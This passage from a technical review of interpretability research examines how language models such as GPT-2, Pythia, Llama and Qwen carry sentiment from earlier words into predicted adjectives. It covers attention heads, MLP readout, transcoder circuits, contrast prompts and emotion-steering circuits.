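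The Gemma result is compatible with the mood-story result, in which punctuation accounted for 28% of the effect in Gemma-2B. The mood-story test measured how far the logits shifted, while the puzzle test counted only changes of answer, which a 28% contribution might rarely cause. The extra training on puzzles could also have changed how the model uses punctuation.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much earlier text a single token retains. They trained a decoder to reconstruct everything before a token from that token's activations alone, and scored each token by the decoder's error:

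$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ combines the token's activations from all layers. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the error was lowest for punctuation and determiners such as "the", and among the highest for nouns. This is consistent with commas and periods acting as summary tokens in the mood stories, but less consistent with repeated nouns and names also doing so there and in the movie prompt. The error measures what a decoder can recover, which may be more than the model uses.

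Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted all punctuation from test questions. In four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points on questions about long texts and by about 1 point on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The larger loss on long texts fits the distance effect in Pythia-2.8B. But besides removing any information stored at a comma, deleting it makes the text harder to parse and shifts every later word to a new position. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) separates these effects for words like "the" and "of" in models trained for the purpose. Deleting the words lowered scores on grammar tests more than leaving them in place and blocking all attention to and from them. Part of the loss from deletion therefore does not come from losing information stored at the deleted tokens, and the same is probably true of commas.

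## How valence becomes a predicted adjective

In GPT-2 small, attention moves valence from the adjective, the verb and the second "movie" to the final "is" of the running prompt. The model then has to turn that valence into a higher score for "terrible" than for "great". The fourth premise of the common answer is that late components perform this step, the readout.

### From a valence direction to a word score

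The choice between "bad" and "good" depends only on how far the final stream extends along the difference between their unembedding vectors, $d = u_{bad} - u_{good}$. If the stream holds valence along another direction, some component has to read it and write along $d$.

An attention head can convert valence from $v$ to $d$ while copying it, because its matrix can take valence stored along $v$ at the adjective and write it along $d$ at the last position. An MLP neuron can also make this conversion at the last position. Suppose the stream at "is" has a valence of −4 along $v$, and a neuron that responds to negative valence has an activation of 4. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the stream's product with $d$, the neuron adds 2 logits in favour of "bad". After a positive adjective, this neuron would stay at zero, so a different neuron would have to raise the score of "good". One valence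 scale in the residual stream can therefore feed separate groups of neurons for positive and negative words.

### How MLP layers promote groups of words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, proposed that MLP neurons build predictions in roughly this way. They treated a layer's output as a sum of value vectors $v_i$, each weighted by the activation $m_i$ of its neuron. Adding one of these terms to a stream $x$ changes the probability of a word $w$ by a factor of its own:

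$$p(w) \propto e^{u_w\cdot x}\; e^{m_i\,(u_w\cdot v_i)}$$

The product $u_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so each neuron has a fixed ranking of the vocabulary. The neuron's activation on a given prompt determines how strongly that ranking affects the prediction.

To see whether the rankings make sense, graduate students looked for themes shared by at least four of the top 30 words for each of 120 randomly chosen value vectors in 12-layer GPT-2. One vector, for example, promoted "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". About 37% of the words fitted a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. Many neurons promote related words, but most of the top words in GPT-2 fitted no theme the students could see.

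The experiment closest to valence concerns toxic language. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten GPT-2 value vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3. On prompts chosen because they tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. GPT-2 therefore has neurons that can push its output towards pleasant vocabulary. Because the researchers set the activations themselves, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these neurons after reading "incredible".

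Geva and colleagues also asked whether MLPs move a word into first place by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other words. In 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at layers that moved the eventual answer into first place. The ten strongest value vectors in those layers gave that word an average score of 1.3. When a layer displaced the leading word, the average score for that word was 0.1, so it seemed to be displaced because other words' scores rose. However, adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one word's score can't fully distinguish promotion from suppression. The logit difference between two words avoids this problem because any amount added to both cancels out.

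Newer models have shown a more complicated pattern. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, a method adapted from Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations for one concept's stories from those for the other's, then split the resulting vector into each layer's contribution.

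In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the MLPs in layers 8 to 21 reduced the contrast between the two concepts. The layer-10 MLP alone removed about 10% of it. From layer 22 on, the MLPs strengthened the contrast. Similarly, in the middle layers, the MLPs lowered the output scores of words typical of each concept while attention raised them, and the MLP contribution became positive again only from layer 24.

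This need not contradict the earlier finding about promotion, because Geva and colleagues tracked the leading candidates for the next word, while Scherbakov and colleagues tracked words that fit the story as a whole. "Honest" may suit a story about honesty but still be the wrong next word at most positions, where an MLP that lowers its score improves the prediction. Pairs such as compassion and cruelty also differ in much besides valence. Still, the result supports a special role for later MLPs in turning an abstract contrast into words. Evidence from steering also supports this role. Adding a concept vector to Qwen3-8B expressed the concept most strongly at layer 19, just before the MLPs began to reinforce it.

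### A prompt with two valences

In the running prompt, a model can succeed by continuing in the tone of what it has read. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, used a prompt in which this fails:

"Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is"

The right answer is a word like "bad", although the only adjective so far is "good". They also tested a minimal version ("Positive: good. Negative:") and one that begins with an instruction to change the sentiment. For each version they used 100 word pairs from positive to negative and 100 from negative to positive. The words came from a list of ten positive and ten negative adjectives that the model ranked highly, so the 200 cases are probably every positive-negative pairing of those words in both directions.

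The score is the logit of a word with the new valence minus the logit of the original adjective. A positive score counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position of 12-layer GPT-2 and compared successes with failures. The two groups began to separate at about layer 6. After that, the MLPs mostly raised the score, especially in layers 8 and 9, and attention mostly lowered it, except in layer 7.

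The groups had to separate at some layer, because the final score defines them. The layer where they separate also shows only when the difference appears in output words. Information about the label "Negative" could have reached the last position earlier, along a direction that the logit lens doesn't show.

Five attention heads had notable effects. The table lists each head's attention weight from the final "is" to its source word. Much of the remaining weight goes to the start-of-text marker.

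| Head in GPT-2 | Source word | Attention weight | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | "Negative" | 0.57 | New valence |
| 9.7 | "good" | 0.30 | New valence |
| 10.7 | "good" | 0.39 | New valence |
| 10.1 | "good" | 0.54 | Original adjective |
| 10.4 | "good" | 0.39 | Original adjective |

Nguyen and colleagues describe two competing mechanisms. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 preserve the original adjective, while head 7.5, the late MLPs and the other two heads transform it into its opposite.

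Three of these heads also belong to the nine-head circuit that Tigges and colleagues found for the running prompt. In that prompt, heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend from the final "is" to the adjective and make a word of the same valence more likely. They do the same here, where a word of the same valence is the wrong answer. Head 7.5 copies valence from the adjective and verb in the running prompt, and "Negative" is itself a negative word. So these heads may simply pick up valence from whichever words they attend to, with no special role in contrast.

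Head 10.7 probably has little to do with valence. *Copy Suppression* studied this head, which mainly lowers the scores of words that have already appeared. That would explain why it attends to "good" and helps the new word, and why its contribution was especially strong in the failures, when GPT-2 was about to repeat "good". The head would presumably lower the score of "wooden" in the same way after a sentence about a wooden table.

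The score can't separate these possibilities because it compares the new word with the exact word in the prompt. It therefore counts any effect that discourages repetition as a change of valence, and any effect that copies "good" as preserved valence. Comparing "terrible" with "great" after a sentence that contains "good" would remove the problem, since neither word repeats the prompt's adjective.

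### Tracing the label through transcoder features

To see what the MLPs contribute, Nguyen and colleagues replaced them with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from features that are mostly inactive:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training penalises errors in the output and the total activation of the features, which are the entries of $z$. Because few features are active at once, each tends to respond to a narrower range of inputs than an ordinary neuron does. Researchers can interpret a feature by ranking the vocabulary by how strongly each word's embedding would activate it.

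Transcoders also make it possible to follow a signal between layers. Take an early feature $i$ at position 9 (the word "Negative") and a late feature $j$ at position 13 (the final "is"). Leaving aside normalisation, the amount that $i$ sends to $j$ through one attention head is

$$z_i\; a_{13,9}\;\big(w_i^{dec}\,W_{OV}\big)\cdot w_j^{enc}$$

Here $w_i^{dec}$ is what the early feature writes and $w_j^{enc}$ is what the late feature responds to. Nguyen and colleagues started from a late feature, kept the largest contributions to it, and repeated the search backwards to the embedding. In GPT-2, this gave the following path:

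1. At "Negative", feature 318 of the first MLP becomes active. It responds to words such as "negative", "bad" and "unfavorable". A separate feature, number 9570, responds to positive words.
2. Head 7.5 copies this information to the final "is".
3. The MLPs in layers 8 and 9 respond to it there, and the layer-8 MLP also influences the layer-9 one. Features for positive and negative words appear again in layer 9.
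4. The output of these MLPs favours "bad" over "good".

This path closely matches the common answer, with an early detector, a head that carries the detector's signal and a late MLP that makes an evaluative word more likely. In this path, the first MLP also helps recognise a negative word, a role that the patching results for the running prompt neither confirmed nor ruled out.

But the path starts at the label "Negative", which names a valence rather than expressing one as "horrible" does. Nguyen and colleagues report no corresponding feature at the adjective. Feature 318 may also only pass on valence already in the embedding. The evidence for the path comes from attribution on one type of prompt. Switching off only feature 318 at "Negative" would show whether GPT-2 depends on it.

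### Why adding "not" reverses the pattern

Nguyen and colleagues also ended the prompt with "This movie is not". The right answer is then "good", because "not good" makes the sentence negative. The score therefore becomes the logit of the original adjective minus the logit of its opposite.

Under this score, the heads' effects mostly reversed in GPT-2. Head 10.1 now raised the score, and heads that had favoured the new valence now lowered it. Much of this reversal follows from how the score is defined. If head 10.1 adds 1 logit to "good" in both prompts, it contributes −1 without "not" and +1 with it, even though it does the same thing each time. A model that ignored "not" and always preferred "good" would fail every case without "not" and pass every case with it.

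The MLPs are harder to explain this way. Nguyen and colleagues list the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 among the largest positive contributors in the "not" prompts as well. If so, these layers favour "bad" after "is" and "good" after "is not", which would mean they take the negation into account. They could do so because "not" is the last token in these prompts, so its embedding is in the residual stream they receive. In Pythia-410M, by contrast, the late MLPs changed sign from layer 15 on, as they would if they kept pushing towards the label's valence. A direct test would use the same word pair with and without "not" and track the scores of "good" and "bad" separately.

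### Weaker MLPs in Pythia and Llama

The pattern was similar in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. Attention in layers 13 to 15 raised the score for the new valence. From layer 16 on, attention lowered that score and the MLPs raised it. Heads 13.10 and 15.7 carried information from the label, head 13.1 took information from the adjective, and head 17.9 favoured repeating the adjective.

The traced circuits differ more. In Pythia, the only transcoder features on the path are at the label, in layers 0 and 4, and the rest of the path to the answer consists of attention heads. The circuit in Llama-3.2-1B has a single MLP feature, in layer 1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention does more to change the valence in these two models than in GPT-2.

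The absence of Pythia's late MLPs from the diagram would weaken the fourth premise if it meant that they were unnecessary. A model could do the whole readout with attention, because a head can write directly along the difference between two output words. But the search keeps only the strongest contributors to a chosen feature, so a missing component may still contribute, and Pythia's late MLPs did raise the score in the layer-by-layer measurements. Ablating the late MLPs at the last position in all three models would give a fairer comparison.

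### Scaling a single head

Nguyen and colleagues tested the heads by multiplying the value vector at one position by a number $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, nothing changes. An $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies what the head copies from that position, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it.

In GPT-2, amplifying what head 7.5 takes from the label raised both the logit difference and the success rate, as did reversing what head 10.1 takes from the original adjective. Both effects levelled off at high values of $\alpha$, which went up to 1,024. Normalisation should produce this levelling off, because the model rescales the stream before it computes the word scores. Once one head's output dominates the stream, making it larger hardly changes those scores.

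Changing both heads worked no better than amplifying head 7.5 alone. By layer 10, the amplified signal from layer 7 had already reduced the effect of head 10.1.

The more realistic test used sentences from movie reviews. GPT-2 read a sentence with its label, followed by the opposite label, and had to write a full new version of the sentence to match. The position of the valenced word varied, so Nguyen and colleagues amplified only what head 7.5 takes from the new label. A classifier's output changed in under 50% of cases without amplification and in over 90% with strong amplification, while the number of edited words changed by less than 10%. Amplifying head 13.10 in Pythia-410M raised the rate from 60% to over 90%, and the number of edited words changed by less than 20%.

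These results show that strengthening the label signal is enough to control the valence of a whole sentence. Nguyen and colleagues amplified head 7.5 but didn't ablate it, so they didn't show that GPT-2 normally depends on it. They also don't report scaling randomly chosen heads at the same position. That control matters because *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* found that random heads can be as easy to exploit as carefully selected ones, although that study optimised its interventions much more freely.

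### Opposite of the adjective or match for the label

A model could answer the contrast prompt by finding the opposite of "good", or by ignoring "good" and producing any word that suits the label "Negative". Nguyen and colleagues favour a version of the first account, in which the model combines the label with the original adjective. Two of the three GPT-2 heads that favour the new word do read "good", but one of those is the repetition suppressor, so the evidence for such a combination is thin.

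A mislabelled example would separate the accounts:

"Positive: This movie is bad. Negative: This movie is"

The model should now score "great" above "terrible" if it finds the opposite of the adjective, and "terrible" above "great" if it matches the label. The existing word pairs can also be used to test this. If GPT-2 finds opposites, "beautiful" should raise the score of "ugly" more than that of "boring". A label match would raise both, in proportions that don't depend on the original adjective.

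### Valence of the text so far and of the text to come

The contrast prompt also separates the valence of the sentence the model has just read from the valence of the word it needs to predict. At the final "is", the sentence is positive but the next word should be negative. In an ordinary review, the two would match, so a probe that reads "negative" from the stream could be detecting either.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured the difference across 3.3 million tokens of their stories. They took Qwen3-8B's position along a concept vector at each token and correlated it with how strongly the surrounding words belong to one side of the concept pair.

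- The correlation with the current word was 0.36 near layer 1 and fell to 0.075 by the output.
- The correlation with earlier words levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 at layer 22.
- The correlation with later words started near zero and rose to 0.14 at layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 32.

In Qwen3-8B, the stream therefore reflects mainly the current word in early layers, the preceding text in middle layers and, increasingly, the coming text in late layers. The correlation with later words kept rising after the correlation with earlier words had levelled off. Stories tend to stay on their subject, which would produce some correlation with later words even if the model only recorded earlier ones, but this can't easily explain the continued rise.

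The correlation with later words is still weak, since even 0.21 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation. The result concerns concepts in general, but if valence behaves the same way, a valence direction fitted at the adjective in an early layer may be a poor measure of what a late layer is about to output.

### Emotion circuits for generation

Studies of emotion recognition, such as Tak and colleagues' work on Llama 3.2 1B, concern the text a model reads. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the text a model writes, mainly using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They wrote 160 everyday situations, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told the model to reply with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust, including combinations such as an angry reply to good news.

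For each outcome, they subtracted the average activation over the six emotions. This cancels the valence of the event, which is the same in all six cases, and leaves the effect of the instruction. At the last token of the prompt, the activations visibly clustered by emotion from layer 9. When averaged over events, they were already separable by emotion at layer 0. The instruction therefore affects the last token from the first layer, but its effect becomes one of the largest differences there only about a third of the way through the layers.

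The resulting vectors might represent the emotion of the reply or just the word "anger" in the instruction. Wang and colleagues removed the instruction and added the vectors in layers 11 to 20. GPT-4o-mini judged that 91% of the replies had the intended emotion, so the vectors can produce an emotional style without the word in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the neurons and heads that write along these vectors. Removing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply lowered the activations' projection onto the emotion vector, and removing more added little, so a few neurons write much of the signal. But they had selected these neurons for writing along that vector, and they measured the projection again rather than the emotion of the replies, so the result isn't strong evidence that the replies depend on these neurons.

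Finally, they combined about 560 neurons and heads into a circuit for each emotion and pushed each component towards its usual activation for that emotion. The intended emotion appeared in 99.65% of replies to new events, slightly more often than when they instructed the model to express it.

Wang and colleagues infer that different emotions use separate neurons but share attention heads, because the emotions' circuits overlapped by an average of 5.6% for neurons and 45.4% for heads. That contrast may arise mostly because there are far fewer heads than neurons to choose from. If the selected heads were spread evenly across layers, each circuit would include about 10 of the 24 heads in each layer, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 42%. Two random selections of 10 from 8,192 neurons would overlap by only about 0.1%. By this measure, the overlap in neurons is far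 greater than expected by chance, while the overlap in heads is only slightly greater.

The method transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding the vectors produced happiness and surprise in over 92% of replies, but the other four emotions in under 5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to express negative emotions when steered. But the model expressed those emotions in at least 84% of cases when instructed to, so the vectors or their strength may have been wrong for this model.

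In Qwen, random controls were also less clearly distinct from targeted removals. Removing one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. We can therefore learn little about this model from the ranking of single heads.

Applying the circuits at double strength gave Qwen an average success rate of 66%. The rate depended heavily on the event:

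| Event | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8% | 32% | 100% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 8% | 43% | 100% | 38% | 98% | 100% |
| Bad | 39% | 96% | 60% | 53% | 87% | 100% |

Sadness was three times as easy to produce after bad news as after good news, and happiness was harder to produce after bad news. The circuits were supposed to control the reply regardless of the event, but in Qwen the valence of the preceding text still influenced the reply, much as "good" influences the next adjective in GPT-2.
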